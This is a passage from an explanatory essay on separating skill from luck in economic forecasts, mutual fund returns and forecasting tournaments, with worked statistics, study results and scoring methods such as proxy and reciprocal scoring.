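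A few very bad forecasts raise the average error for the quarter, which makes everyone else look better. The researchers removed the worst-scoring fifth and reran the test. None of the four best forecasters now scored better than the range expected from luck, and the researchers concluded that most participants have "approximately equal forecasting ability".

### Why luck matters so much

The squared error of a GDP forecast splits into parts much as the score of a single probability forecast does. Let u be the surprise, meaning the gap between actual growth and the best possible forecast, and let d be the forecaster's own mistake. The squared error is:

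(u − d)² = u² − 2ud + d²

The first term is the same for everyone, the last measures the forecaster's own mistake, and the middle term is luck. Suppose the best possible forecast is 2.5%, a gloomy economist says 1.5%, and growth turns out to be −1%. The best possible forecast has a squared error of 12.25, while the economist's is only 6.25. Dividing both by the quarter's average squared error adjusts for how hard the quarter was to forecast, but the economist still has the lower score.

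If surprises have a standard deviation of σ, it takes about 2.8² × 4σ² / d² forecasts to tell a perfect forecaster from one whose typical mistake is d, by the same standard as in the earlier tables. A σ of one percentage point roughly fits the year-ahead errors for euro-area growth in *All Forecasters Are Not the Same* (Rich and Tracy, 2024), a later version of their paper. If the typical mistake is half a point, it takes about 125 forecasts, or 31 years of quarterly surveys, while the average participant in the US data stayed for five years.

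Comparing year-ahead forecasts would take even longer than 31 years, because forecasts made in successive quarters cover overlapping periods, and one recession can make several in a row inaccurate. If an economist also leans optimistic or pessimistic for years at a time, four quarterly forecasts provide little more information than one, and the comparison would take more than a century.

Scoring forecasters on more variables helps separate skill from luck less than it seems to, because one recession affects growth, unemployment and house building together. Qu, Timmermann and Zhu (2020) warn in *Do Any Economists Have Superior Forecasting Skills?* that good results across many variables in one period may come from a single lucky judgment.

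Economists' forecasts are also similar to one another. Clements (2020), in *Are Some Forecasters' Probability Assessments of Macro Variables Better*, notes that the media often report GDP and inflation forecasts, so forecasters can easily see what others expect. Some may herd, deliberately staying close to the consensus, because being wrong alone can damage a reputation more than being wrong with everyone else. If the consensus is good and everyone moves halfway toward it, their mistakes shrink by half and it takes four times as many forecasts to tell the forecasters apart.

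It isn't clear how much herding happens in these surveys. Rich and Tracy think the ECB survey's anonymity probably rules out strategic motives. They also find that forecasters who disagree more with the consensus tend to be less accurate, so staying near it may simply be sensible.

Statisticians keep revising GDP after they first publish it, and such revisions can also change whether an individual forecaster appears better than luck. Clements compared forecasts with the first published figures and then with figures from two quarters later. The overall pattern barely changed, but the best short-range inflation forecaster was significantly better than luck only when judged against the first published figures.

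### Was "equal ability" too strong a conclusion?

Failing to show that the best forecaster is skilled is different from showing that everyone is equally good. D'Agostino and colleagues' own results suggest that people do differ. After they removed the worst fifth, the gap between the forecaster a quarter of the way down the ranking and the one three-quarters of the way down was wider than luck would produce for all four kinds of forecast:

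| Forecast | Actual gap in scores | Approximate gap expected from luck |
|---|---|---|
| GDP, current quarter | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Inflation, current quarter | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| GDP, one year ahead | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Inflation, one year ahead | 0.38 | 0.28 |

Removing the worst scorers should have narrowed the actual gap, because some of them were just unlucky and luck varied less among the people who remained. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, these gaps imply a reliability of about 0.4 to 0.55. That estimate is well above zero, though it is probably too high, because a habitual pessimist who takes part during a long slump will look consistently good.

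Even when forecasters differ in skill, the best one can fail to stand out, because the top place often goes to someone with a short record and a lot of luck. Harvey and Liu criticise a similar test of mutual funds because its resampling can leave a simulated fund with too few months of data, which exaggerates luck and hides skill. This test avoids that flaw because each simulated forecaster makes exactly as many forecasts as the real one. But short records cause a similar problem when the test includes all 309 people, so the results for those with at least ten forecasts deserve more weight.

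Errors in the data may also hide differences in skill. Clements (2022), in *Forecaster Efficiency, Accuracy and Disagreement*, leaves out surveys from before the Philadelphia Fed took over because the organisers may have given newcomers the identification numbers of people who had left. More than half of the quarters D'Agostino and colleagues studied come from that period. If two people share a number, their combined score will tend to be closer to average than their separate scores.

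### Stronger evidence from probability forecasts

The US survey also asks participants to divide 100% among several ranges of growth and inflation. Clements applied the shuffling test to these probabilities, using 150 surveys from 1981 to 2018 and including only people who had made at least five forecasts at the relevant horizon. The main score was a variant of the Brier score that penalises forecasters less when the outcome falls in a range next to the one they favoured.

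The differences between forecasters were clearest late in the year. In probability forecasts of the current year's GDP growth made in the fourth quarter, the person a quarter of the way down the ranking scored 0.39, while luck alone would produce a score between 0.52 and 0.71. When the same survey asked for a single number instead of probabilities, the person in that position scored 0.70, within the 0.66 to 0.78 range expected from luck. The score at that position was also within the range expected from luck for probability forecasts made in the first quarter.

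Clements suggests that probability forecasts take more work and are harder to copy, so people who put in more effort can do better than others. Leaving out newcomers' forecasts made little difference, so inexperience doesn't seem to be the reason.

Confidence may also matter. By the fourth quarter, most of the year's inflation has already happened, so a well-informed forecaster can justifiably be almost certain. In 18 of 29 years, one participant put nearly all the probability on the correct range and got a score that rounded to zero (lower is better). The same person's score in 2004 was more than six times the average, but their average score over the 29 years was still about half the typical one.

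Clements also checked whether accuracy persisted from 1981–1999 to 2000–2018, among the 17 to 20 people who had made at least 15 forecasts in each period. The rank correlations were:

| Forecast | Probabilities | Single numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| Inflation | 0.58 | 0.68 |

The GDP correlation of 0.37 is not statistically significant, but with so few forecasters the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.7. The result is therefore poor evidence that skill at forecasting GDP doesn't last. The forecasters in this test had also stayed in the survey for many years, so they may not be typical.

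Some persistent differences come from correctable habits. In the 2022 paper, Clements studied the 50 people who forecast most often between 1990 and 2017, and adjusted each forecast using the forecaster's own past errors. For example, if growth usually turns out less extreme than an economist predicts, the adjustment makes that economist's next forecast less extreme. For current-quarter forecasts, 40% of the forecasters differed significantly in accuracy from the average forecaster before the adjustment, and 24% did afterwards. Luck alone should produce about 10%. For forecasts a year ahead, the share fell from 16% to about 8%.

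This suggests that some economists do worse because they keep making the same mistake, and that few have special insight into the coming year. But correcting for such mistakes may not keep working. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* argues that economists' systematic errors change over time because the economy's structure changes in ways nobody can foresee.

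### Skill that depends on conditions

An economist can be among the best in calm periods and among the worst in a crisis. Rich and Tracy tested for this in the ECB survey, using between 21 and 34 people with at least 50 forecasts of a given variable. For each person they fitted a line:

own error = α + λ × average error of all forecasters + noise

A forecaster with a negative α and a λ above 1 does well when forecasting is easy but gets worse faster than others as it becomes harder. A positive α and a λ below 1 indicate the opposite pattern. Most forecasters fell into one of these two groups, and few were better or worse than average in all conditions. The hypothesis that all forecasters were the same was rejected in every case except single-number forecasts of inflation a year ahead.

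The 2024 version ranks 33 people by how accurate their fitted lines imply they would be at forecasting GDP a year ahead. Here are four of them, identified by their survey numbers:

| Forecaster | Rank when the average error is 0.25 points | 1 point | 2 points | 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 36 | 32 | 33 | 31 | 30 |
| 37 | 1 | 8 | 21 | 25 |
| 94 | 29 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

Forecaster 37's record in quiet years may be a poor guide to their performance in a recession. However, the rankings for volatile conditions are based on few observations. The average error exceeded 1.45 points in only about 10% of quarters, and the largest errors came around the 2008 financial crisis. A forecaster who happened to be pessimistic in 2008 would therefore seem skilled at forecasting in volatile conditions.

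Noise also creates some of the apparent trade-off between calm and volatile conditions, because when luck makes a fitted line too steep, it usually makes its starting point too low as well. The formal tests suggest that the differences aren't all due to noise, but the split into two groups is probably less sharp than it looks.

Comparing each forecaster's accuracy across variables and time horizons gives better evidence of lasting differences. For probability forecasts, a person's relative accuracy on one variable or horizon typically correlated at 0.7 to 0.8 with their relative accuracy on another. For single-number forecasts, the correlation was usually 0.2 to 0.4, and people who were good at forecasting GDP a year ahead were no better than others at forecasting inflation.

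Researchers still disagree about how to allow for overlapping forecasts. Meyler (2020), in *Forecast performance in the ECB SPF*, at first found apparently good and bad forecasters in the ECB survey, but the evidence disappeared after an adjustment for the overlap. Rich and Tracy object that Meyler's method compares only surveys four quarters apart, which leaves at most 20 forecasts per person in each comparison. With so few forecasts, a real difference between forecasters could easily go undetected.

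Hounyo and Lahiri (2023), in *Are Some Forecasters Really Better than Others?*, found convincing evidence that some forecasters in the US survey are better than others, contrary to D'Agostino and colleagues. They used a bootstrap that allows errors to be correlated between people and over time.

This result is hard to interpret because when Rich and Tracy applied the same test to the ECB survey, even the worst forecaster did better than the range that luck would supposedly produce for last place. The median score for GDP a year ahead was 0.995, compared with a luck range of 1.76 to 2.59, although the scoring method keeps the typical score close to 1. Forecasters can't all be better than one another, so the test seems to measure something other than relative skill.

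### Individuals against the average

Anyone who needs a GDP forecast can average everyone's. Qu and colleagues tested whether individual economists could beat this average, using monthly forecasts of 14 American economic variables that Bloomberg collected from hundreds of people and firms. Some of their tests involved more than 1,000 comparisons, of which about 50 would look significant at the 5% level by luck alone. After allowing for this, they found many economists who beat a simple statistical model, but hardly any who beat the average of their peers.

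An economist can be better than all the others and still do worse than their average forecast, because averaging cancels out many individual mistakes. Suppose unpredictable surprises in GDP growth have a standard deviation of one percentage point, and 50 economists make independent mistakes of about half a point each. Each economist's expected squared error is 1.25, but their average forecast's is about 1.005. An economist whose mistakes are half as large has an expected squared error of about 1.06, which is better than any of the 50 but worse than their average.

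## Why does fund performance barely persist?

Skill might add a percentage point or two a year to a fund's returns, while luck moves those returns by several points, so most records are too short to show which managers are skilled. Funds that hold similar stocks also rise and fall together, so a whole group can rank near the top for a few years and then near the bottom without any change in its managers' skill. And when investors spot a good manager, they add money until the manager's advantage shrinks.

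Most of the evidence comes from American mutual funds, which pool money from the public to buy stocks or bonds. The managers of an active fund choose investments they hope will beat the market, while an index fund copies a market index at low cost.

### Why it can take a century to detect a good manager

Suppose a manager has an alpha of 1% a year. The fund's tracking error, the standard deviation of the yearly gap between its return and its benchmark's, is 5%. Researchers judge alpha by its t-statistic, which is the average alpha divided by its standard error. After T years, the manager should expect:

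t = 1% / (5% / √T) = 0.2 × √T

A t-statistic of about 2 is the usual standard for ruling out luck, and reaching it takes 100 years. Even then, bad luck pulls the result below 2 half the time. The manager needs 196 years for an 80% chance of passing.

A larger alpha can be detected sooner, but often not soon enough. *Paradox of Skill*, published by IFA, a firm that recommends index funds, gives 6% as a typical figure for the noise in American stock funds. At that level, a 2% alpha takes 36 years to detect, and the manager will probably have retired by then.

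Using monthly instead of annual returns doesn't reduce the number of years needed to detect skill, even though it provides 12 times as many data points. The monthly alpha is only 1%/12, or 0.083%, while the monthly tracking error is 5%/√12, or 1.44%. After T years the t-statistic is (0.083/1.44) × √(12T), which is again 0.2 × √T. The extra data points don't help because a fund's average growth over a period depends only on its values at the start and end. Monthly data do give a better estimate of how volatile the fund is and which market factors it follows.

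More independent decisions would help. The investment researcher Richard Grinold expressed this in 1989 as the "fundamental law of active management":

information ratio = information coefficient × √breadth

The information ratio is alpha divided by tracking error, or 0.2 in the example. The information coefficient is the correlation between the manager's forecasts of returns and the actual returns. Breadth is the number of independent bets the manager makes each year. A coefficient of 0.05 is tiny, equivalent to being right on 52.5% of up-or-down calls, but a manager who makes enough bets can still build a convincing record with it:

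| Independent bets a year | Information ratio | Years to reach a t-statistic of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.2 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 16 |
| 400 | 1.0 | 4 |

In each row the manager makes 1,600 bets in total. Researching another unrelated company adds a bet, but splitting a year's return into months does not.

Real managers have less breadth than trades. Four hundred purchases that all depend on interest rates falling are closer to one bet than to 400. A manager's forecasts may also work better in some years than in others. *Active Risk and Information Ratio* therefore recommends estimating the information ratio by dividing the average information coefficient by the coefficient's standard deviation. With 400 bets a year, luck alone gives the coefficient a standard deviation of 0.05. If the manager's true coefficient also varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 0.10, the information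 ratio falls from 1.0 to 0.45, and the wait grows from four years to 20.

Restrictions on trading also make skill harder to detect. The CFA Institute, which certifies investment professionals, adds a term to the law, the transfer coefficient, to measure how fully a portfolio reflects its manager's forecasts. For example, a fund that can't bet against stocks wastes much of what its manager knows about bad companies. If restrictions halve the information ratio, detection takes four times as long.

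### Two tests with opposite conclusions

With thousands of funds, a few will have spectacular records by luck. But researchers can check whether the whole spread of records is wider than luck would produce, even if they can't tell which managers are skilled.

A bootstrap test can help separate skill from luck in fund returns. The test subtracts each fund's estimated alpha from its monthly returns, which removes any skill but keeps the ups and downs. It then draws at random from these adjusted returns to build thousands of artificial histories, and compares the artificial alphas with the real ones.

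*Can Mutual Fund "Stars" Really Pick Stocks?* (Kosowski, Timmermann and colleagues, 2005) applied such a test to 1,788 funds that had existed for at least five years between 1975 and 2002. By luck alone, nine would be expected to have an estimated alpha above 10% a year after costs, but 29 did. The researchers concluded that a substantial minority of managers picked stocks well enough to more than cover their costs.

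Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, studied 3,156 funds between 1984 and 2006 and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that most funds that appeared to beat their benchmarks through skill had probably just been lucky. Funds around the 90th percentile had beaten their benchmarks by more than 3.3% a year after costs. But in about 90% of simulations where every manager had just enough skill to cover costs, the fund at the 90th percentile beat its benchmark by even more than the real one did, relative to the uncertainty in the estimate.

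The economist John Cochrane's *Fama and French Mutual Funds notes* illustrates why the method can detect skill with the example of one manager who earns 5% every year and another who loses 5% every year. Subtracting each manager's average return leaves no variation, so luck can't explain the gap between them. Real returns vary a great deal, which leaves far more room for luck.

The two teams simulated luck differently. In their main test, Kosowski and colleagues reshuffled each fund's unexplained returns separately, while Fama and French drew whole calendar months and used the same months for every fund. Funds own many of the same stocks, so if 100 funds hold the same technology companies, one good month can lift them all. Reshuffling each fund separately removes this shared luck from the simulation, so a real cluster of lucky funds looks like evidence of skill.

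Fama and French also changed the other features of the test one at a time. This is how often the real fund at the 95th percentile beat its simulated counterpart, after costs:

| Method of simulation | Funds included | Period | Share of simulations beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each fund separately | At least 60 months of returns | 1975–2002 | More than 99% |
| All funds together | At least 60 months of returns | 1975–2002 | 82% |
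| All funds together | At least 8 months of returns | 1975–2002 | 68% |
| All funds together | At least 8 months of returns | 1984–2006 | 24% |

The choice of period made the largest difference. Fama and French suggest that skilled managers may have lost their advantage or left for hedge funds, that an influx of mediocre managers may have made them harder to detect, or that errors in the older data may have inflated the early results. Alpha Architect's *Can mutual fund stars still pick stocks?* describes a later replication by Timothy Riley, who got results similar to Kosowski and colleagues' for 1975–2002 but found no evidence that managers had enough skill to cover their costs in 2003–2017.

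The method affects the result even when the funds and period are the same. *New Evidence on Mutual Fund Performance* (Blake, Caulfield and colleagues, 2017) applies two tests to British stock funds from 1998 to 2008. Before management fees, 5% of managers did better than luck in the test that simulates each fund separately, but none did in the test that simulates all funds together.

### Each test has a flaw

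Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, checked the tests on data where they knew which funds had alpha. They removed all alpha from real fund returns, then added alpha back to a few randomly chosen funds.

Harvey and Liu tried a version of Kosowski and colleagues' test on simulated five-year histories in which no fund had any alpha. The test should have falsely detected skill 5% of the time, but it did so between 8.5% and 23.2% of the time, depending on which part of the fund ranking they examined.

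Fama and French's test usually missed real skill. When Harvey and Liu gave 5% of funds an information ratio of 0.75, nearly four times that of the manager who needs a century to demonstrate skill, the test had at most a 15% chance of detecting that any funds were skilled. Funds with short histories caused the problem. A fund with 23 months of real returns might have only 11 months in a simulation, and such a short record can produce a very large t-statistic by luck. These results raised the threshold that real funds had to beat.

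Harvey and Liu recommend simulating all funds together, as Fama and French did, but either excluding funds with fewer than 60 months of returns or discarding implausible simulated results. Excluding funds risks favouring those that survived, while discarding implausible results keeps most of the short-lived funds. When Harvey and Liu applied the corrected tests to real funds, the evidence for skill fell between the two earlier conclusions.

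Even a sound test often misses a few skilled managers among many unskilled ones. With the 60-month rule, the best detection rate in the same simulation rose only to 22.4%. The highest t-statistic averaged 2.94 among the skilled funds and 2.65 among the much more numerous unskilled funds. Failing to find skill in data like these is therefore weak evidence that no manager has it.

Fama and French argue that their simulations do have power, because with thousands of funds they can estimate precisely how widely ability varies. They estimate that the standard deviation of true alpha, before the fees and other costs in a fund's expense ratio, is about 1.25% a year, with a plausible range of 0.75% to 1.75%. This is compatible with Harvey and Liu's result, because it is easier to estimate the spread of ability across a whole industry, assuming ability follows a bell curve, than to detect a small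 skilled minority.

For an individual fund, the estimate is discouraging. The average standard error of a fund's alpha was 3.4% a year, so the reliability of the estimated alphas was roughly:

1.25² / (1.25² + 3.4²) ≈ 0.12

An investor who sees a fund with an alpha five points above average should therefore expect a true advantage of about 0.6 points before costs. The average fund had more than nine years of data, but short-lived and volatile funds raise the average error, so a diversified fund with a long history would have a more reliable record.

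### Why winners stay on top and then collapse

A single year's results are even less reliable. Larry Swedroe's *Sorting Luck From Skill* cites research that attributed about 92% of the variation in performance between funds to noise. If the other 8% reflects lasting skill, a fund in the top quarter one year has about a 28% chance of being there the next year, compared with 25% if there were no skill.

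Real persistence swings far more widely than this. S&P Dow Jones Indices, which earns money from index funds that follow its indexes, tracks American funds in a regular scorecard. Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues, in *U.S. Persistence Scorecard*, cover results up to the end of 2025. For funds that own the stocks of large companies, the share of the top quarter that stayed there for two more years was:

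| Year in the top quarter | Still there in both of the next two years |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 0% |
| 2022 | 0% |
| 2023 | 29% |
| Expected from independent luck | 6.25% |
| Expected if 8% of the variation is lasting skill | About 9% |

If only independent luck were involved, about 11 of the 173 top funds in 2023 would have stayed on top, give or take three, but 50 did. About ten of the 164 top funds in 2021 would have stayed by luck, but none did. None of the 2021 group lasted four more years either, which is much less surprising because, on average, fewer than one would have done so by luck.

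Rankings can also reverse. Among funds that hold small-company stocks, 58% of those in the top quarter for 2015–2020 fell to the bottom quarter for 2020–2025, and less than 3% stayed in the top quarter. Of the funds that started in the bottom quarter, 31% rose to the top quarter and none stayed where they were. If each fund's luck were independent, no more than about a quarter of either group should have moved to the opposite quarter.

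The most likely explanation for the swings in persistence is that many funds share an investment style, although the scorecard doesn't test this. Suppose half of the funds own fast-growing companies and the other half cheap, unfashionable ones. The first group will stay at the top while fast-growing companies do well, and the groups will swap places when cheap companies do better. If the luck of any two funds has a correlation of 0.2, 173 funds provide about as much information as five independent ones, so large swings in persistence are unsurprising.

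Ganti and colleagues take the poor four-year results as evidence that outperformance tends to come from luck. Swings in the returns of different investment styles weaken that inference, because they can hide a manager's skill as well as make an unskilled manager look good. For example, a good stock-picker who specialises in growing companies will fall in the rankings when such companies do badly.

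Carhart's study of persistence supports the style explanation. The best tenth of funds in one year beat the worst tenth by about eight percentage points the following year. Common factors in stock returns accounted for 4.6 of those points, differences in expenses for 0.7, and trading costs for 1.0. Most of the remaining 1.7 points came from the worst funds.

The eight-point gap did not last. Adjusting only for the overall market, Choi and Zhao found that the gap between the best and worst tenths of funds fell from 0.74% a month in 1963–1993 to 0.23% in 1994–2018, when it was no longer statistically significant. With further adjustments for company size, cheapness and momentum, the later gap was −0.03%. Kosowski and colleagues disagree with Carhart about the earlier period, because they found using their bootstrap that the top tenth of funds kept a significant advantage even after adjusting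 for style.

Switching styles at the right time could itself be a skill. But a manager who switches once every five years makes very few independent bets, so their record would take even longer to judge than a stock-picker's.

### How competition hides skill

A fund manager who buys an underpriced stock pushes up its price, which leaves less profit for the next purchase. Rivals who find the same stock push the price up further. If competition cuts a manager's alpha from 2% to 1%, the time needed to detect it rises from 25 years to 100, assuming a tracking error of 5%. By contrast, a weather forecaster can become more accurate without making tomorrow's rain any harder to predict.

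In Berk and Green's model, new money from investors removes the rest of the advantage. Imagine that Ann can beat the market by 3% a year and Ben by 2%, as long as their funds are tiny. Both charge a fee of 1%, and each additional $100 million lowers a fund's return by 0.1 percentage points, because larger orders move prices more. Investors add money until they no longer expect to beat an index fund:

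| Manager | Final size | Advantage when tiny | Lost to size | Fee | Investors' alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | $2 billion | 3% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Ben | $1 billion | 2% | 1% | 1% | 0% |

Ann is the better manager, but the two funds now have the same expected return, so their returns would not distinguish her from Ben however long the record. Her skill shows in the size of her fund. Berk and van Binsbergen measure skill by multiplying a fund's size by its advantage over the benchmark before fees, which gives $20 million a year for Ann and $10 million for Ben.

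The dollar measure can also mislead, because big funds tend to stay big and a small error in the benchmark can therefore look like lasting skill. If the benchmark is too easy to beat by 0.1% a year, a $20 billion fund gets credit for an extra $20 million every year.

Fama and French reject most of the model's predictions about returns. If investors moved their money as the model assumes, active funds would match their benchmarks after costs, but as a group they fell short by about 0.8% to 1.1% a year. Another problem is that active investors can't all have a positive alpha before costs, because one investor's gain is another's loss. Mutual funds could still beat other active investors, but Fama and French found that the funds roughly broke even before expenses.

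Evidence on fund size only partly supports the model. Fama and French found that the spread of true alpha among the best performers was about 1.25% when they included small funds, but only about 0.75% among funds that had reached $250 million, as we would expect if growth erodes a good manager's advantage. But the model also implies that investors should abandon bad managers, and the worst large funds were at least as bad as the worst small ones. Competition for good managers probably reduces persistence, but investors are much slower to leave bad funds than the model assumes.

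*Challenging the Conventional Wisdom on Active Management* (Cremers, Fulkerson and Riley, 2019) reviews 20 years of studies and concludes that the usual view of active managers is too harsh. A trade association's council of active managers supported the work, so the review, like S&P, has backers with a stake in the answer.

### Bad funds and high costs

Poor performance has persisted more than good performance. In Carhart's data, the worst tenth of funds later trailed their benchmarks by 0.40% a month, even after adjusting for style, while the best tenth had no significant alpha. Choi and Zhao estimate that the worst funds' shortfall shrank from 0.28% a month in 1963–1993 to 0.16% in 1994–2018, when it was not statistically significant.

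Ganti and colleagues report that 23% of the worst quarter of American stock funds in 2015–2020 merged or closed within the next five years, compared with 10% of the best quarter, and describe this as persistence at the bottom of the ranking. But only 5% of the worst funds finished in the bottom quarter again, while 31% of the best funds ended up there. The closures show that fund companies get rid of bad records, but are little evidence of whether the managers would have continued to do badly.

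Bond funds have had steadier rankings. Among funds that buy high-yield bonds, which pay more interest because the borrowers are riskier, 18 of the 38 funds in the top quarter in 2015–2020 (47%) stayed there in 2020–2025, about twice as many as expected by luck alone. In one group of safer bond funds, 44% of the bottom quarter over three years stayed there for the next three, and another 24% merged or closed. Lasting differences in fees and risk could explain much of this, so it isn't clear evidence of skill.

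A fund's costs are much easier to predict than its alpha, because anyone can look up the fee, while an alpha of one percentage point a year could take a century to detect. In Fama and French's data, the average active fund beat its benchmark by about 0.4% a year before expenses, a margin within the range of luck, and trailed the benchmark by about 0.9% after expenses. If a fund charges a percentage point more than an otherwise similar one, its investors should expect to earn a point less every year.

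## What can be done when outcomes arrive slowly?

An organisation that needs ten-year forecasts can't wait ten years to find out who is good at making them. It can score people against a crowd's forecasts, test their reasoning, watch how they work, or look at their record on shorter questions. Crowd scoring and reasoning tests are better at ruling out weak forecasters than at picking the best one. Using shorter questions assumes that people who are accurate about next year are also accurate about the next decade, which researchers have barely been able to test.

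### Learning and measurement

Slow outcomes prevent forecasters from learning from their mistakes and observers from measuring the forecasters' accuracy. These problems don't always occur together. Weather forecasters learn quickly from daily feedback, but if everyone learns equally well, there is little difference in skill to measure. Fund managers see prices every day, but luck affects each result so much that they learn little about whether their decisions were good.

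Kahneman and Klein, two psychologists who had long disagreed about expert intuition, argue in *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009) that whether to trust an intuitive judgment depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. An expert's feeling of confidence is not a reliable guide to whether the judgment is sound.

Kahneman and Klein say an environment has "validity" if the available clues have a stable relationship with what happens next. Collins, in *Expertise*, gives poker as an example of an uncertain but valid environment. A good player loses many hands, but the cards provide real information about the odds, so practice helps. The stock market has low validity because prices already reflect most public clues.

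The psychologist Robin Hogarth called learning environments "kind" when feedback is accurate and plentiful, and "wicked" when it is missing or misleading. One of his examples was a doctor who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. The doctor's feedback was fast and plentiful but misleading, because he examined patients' tongues by hand without washing in between and so infected the people he had picked out.

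In 1992, the psychologist James Shanteau listed the kinds of experts who tend to judge well, including weather forecasters, and the kinds who tend to judge badly, including stockbrokers and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists, presumably because they are good at some parts of their job and not others.

In the geopolitical forecasting tournament run by Mellers and colleagues, differences in accuracy between forecasters were stable for years, even though geopolitics should be a bad place to find skill by these standards. They note that the tournament had several of the features that Shanteau links to poor performance, including changing conditions, long delays before feedback, and a reliance on subjective judgment. They also cite a study in which intelligence analysts were more easily swayed than college students by the wording of a risky choice, perhaps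 because the analysts had picked up bad habits on the job.

The tournament results are compatible with Kahneman and Klein, who were explaining how people acquire intuitive skill. A tournament can also measure skill that people already have, and entrants differed in reasoning ability, knowledge and effort from the first day. They had time to look up how often similar events had happened, so they didn't have to rely on intuition. They could also learn from instruction instead of outcomes. *Developing expert political judgment* found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%.

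Slow feedback is a good reason to doubt that 20 years of experience has made someone a better forecaster, but a weaker reason to think that all forecasters are equally good.

### Scoring people against a crowd

A proxy score replaces the unknown outcome with a crowd's forecast. If q is a person's forecast and c is the crowd's, the score on the 0-to-1 scale is:

proxy score = (q − c)²

Someone who says 70% when the crowd says 60% scores 0.01, and lower scores are better. The organisers can calculate this score on the day the question opens. Atanasov and Himmelstein use a doubled version, which ranks people the same way.

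To see why this might work, suppose that the crowd's forecast differs from the true probability p by an error e, so that c = p + e. Then:

(q − c)² = (q − p)² − 2(q − p)e + e²

The first term is the penalty for the forecaster's own error, and the last term is the same for everyone. The middle term is luck, which averages out over many questions if the crowd is unbiased (too high as often as too low) and its errors are unrelated to the forecaster's.

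The luck term in an ordinary Brier score has the same form, with the gap between the outcome and its probability in place of e. For an event with a 50% chance, that gap has a standard deviation of 50 percentage points. If the crowd's error has a standard deviation of ten points, the luck term is one-fifth as large, and the comparison takes one twenty-fifth as many questions. Telling a perfect forecaster from one with a ten-point error would then take about 31 questions instead of 780.

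The gain in practice is much smaller. In Atanasov and Himmelstein's analysis of 515 people from the Good Judgment Project, the correlation between proxy scores on two halves of each person's questions was 0.81, compared with 0.74 for actual accuracy. By the Spearman–Brown formula, proxy scores need about a third fewer questions to be as reliable as accuracy scores. One reason the gain is smaller is that the calculation above leaves out how much each person's errors vary from question to question.

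For *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023) ran an experiment to test proxy scores. They asked 175 people to forecast each of 11 events in politics, economics and public health five times, at three-week intervals. Everyone answered the same questions at the same times, so differences in difficulty and timing couldn't affect how forecasters ranked. Proxy scores correlated at 0.66 with Brier scores on the same questions.

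The more useful test is whether proxy scores on some questions predict accuracy on others. The researchers split the 11 questions into groups of five and six in all 462 possible ways. The average correlation was lower, at 0.44, but records this short are very noisy. Given the single-question reliabilities estimated earlier for the Good Judgment Project, actual Brier scores on two groups of this size should correlate at only about 0.2 to 0.4. The comparison is rough because the participants and questions were different, but proxy scores seem to have been about as informative as actual scores.

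They also tried the Brier score a person should expect if the crowd's probability, c, is correct. Its correlations were almost identical to the proxy score's, at 0.66 and 0.43. For a yes-or-no question, this expected score equals the proxy score plus c(1 − c), which is the same for everyone, so the similar correlations aren't independent confirmation.

In the Good Judgment Project data, proxy scores, which measure closeness to the crowd's forecasts, had a correlation of 0.69 with accuracy on the same questions and 0.60 with accuracy on other questions. The latter correlation was still 0.52 with only each person's first forecast on a question. If noise alone lowered the 0.60, perfect measurement would raise it to about 0.78, so closeness to the crowd is related to accuracy but isn't the same thing.

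### When the crowd is wrong

If the crowd is always ten percentage points too high, a perfect forecaster gets a proxy score of 0.01 on every question, while someone who makes the same mistake as the crowd gets a perfect 0. Asking more questions makes this worse, because the organisers become more certain of the wrong ranking.

A forecasting tournament about threats to humanity shows how this could happen. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions from 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as artificial intelligence and nuclear war. The superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Scored against the superforecasters, someone who said 50% would have had a poor proxy score of 0.23, and someone who said 2.3%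 would have had a perfect score of 0. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, so the actual Brier scores would have been 0.25 for the person who said 50% and 0.95 for the person who said 2.3%.

One surprise could be bad luck, but the superforecasters also gave low probabilities to the results that AI systems achieved on three other tests. On average, they gave the four outcomes a 9.7% chance, compared with 24.6% from the experts. All four outcomes depended on the same rapid progress in AI, so the low forecasts are closer to one mistake than to four. Proxy scoring is most dangerous when a whole crowd misjudges one trend that affects many questions.

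Incentives also matter. The forecasters in the Good Judgment Project analysis worked alone and competed for good Brier scores, so they had no reason to imitate anyone. If they had known they would be ranked by how close their forecasts were to the crowd's, they could have stopped researching and tried to guess what everyone else would say.

In reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, organisers ask people to predict the forecast of another group, often one with a good record, and score them by the squared distance from it. If people can't communicate with the other group, thinking carefully about the question may be the best way to predict what careful forecasters will say. This gives people a reason to work hard on a question about the year 2100, even though they may not live to receive a reward for accuracy.

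The method works badly when a forecaster has private knowledge. Suppose a biologist thinks an outbreak has a 40% chance, based on unpublished results, but expects the other group to say 10%. If she is right about the group, she would be penalised 0.09 for answering 40% and nothing for answering 10%. If she answers 10%, the organisers will never learn what she knows. Proxy scoring at least leaves an honest 40% in the record, where someone could later notice that it was right.

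A more accurate crowd helps, and so does correcting for its bias. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a related method, surrogate scoring, which models this bias and was slightly better than proxy scoring at selecting top forecasters across 14 data sets. Organisers can also wait for outcomes and then calculate how much less accurate the crowd would have been without a particular person, which gives that person credit for useful information nobody else had.

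### Tests and working habits

Organisers can also look for signs of skill in how people think and work. Atanasov and Himmelstein compared many such signs in the same 515 people. Correlations with accuracy on new questions, ignoring whether they are positive or negative, were:

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Past accuracy | 0.74 |
| Closeness to the crowd | 0.60 |
| Average size of updates | 0.45 |
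| Frequency of updates | 0.32 |
| Intelligence tests | 0.27 |
| Political knowledge | 0.10 |
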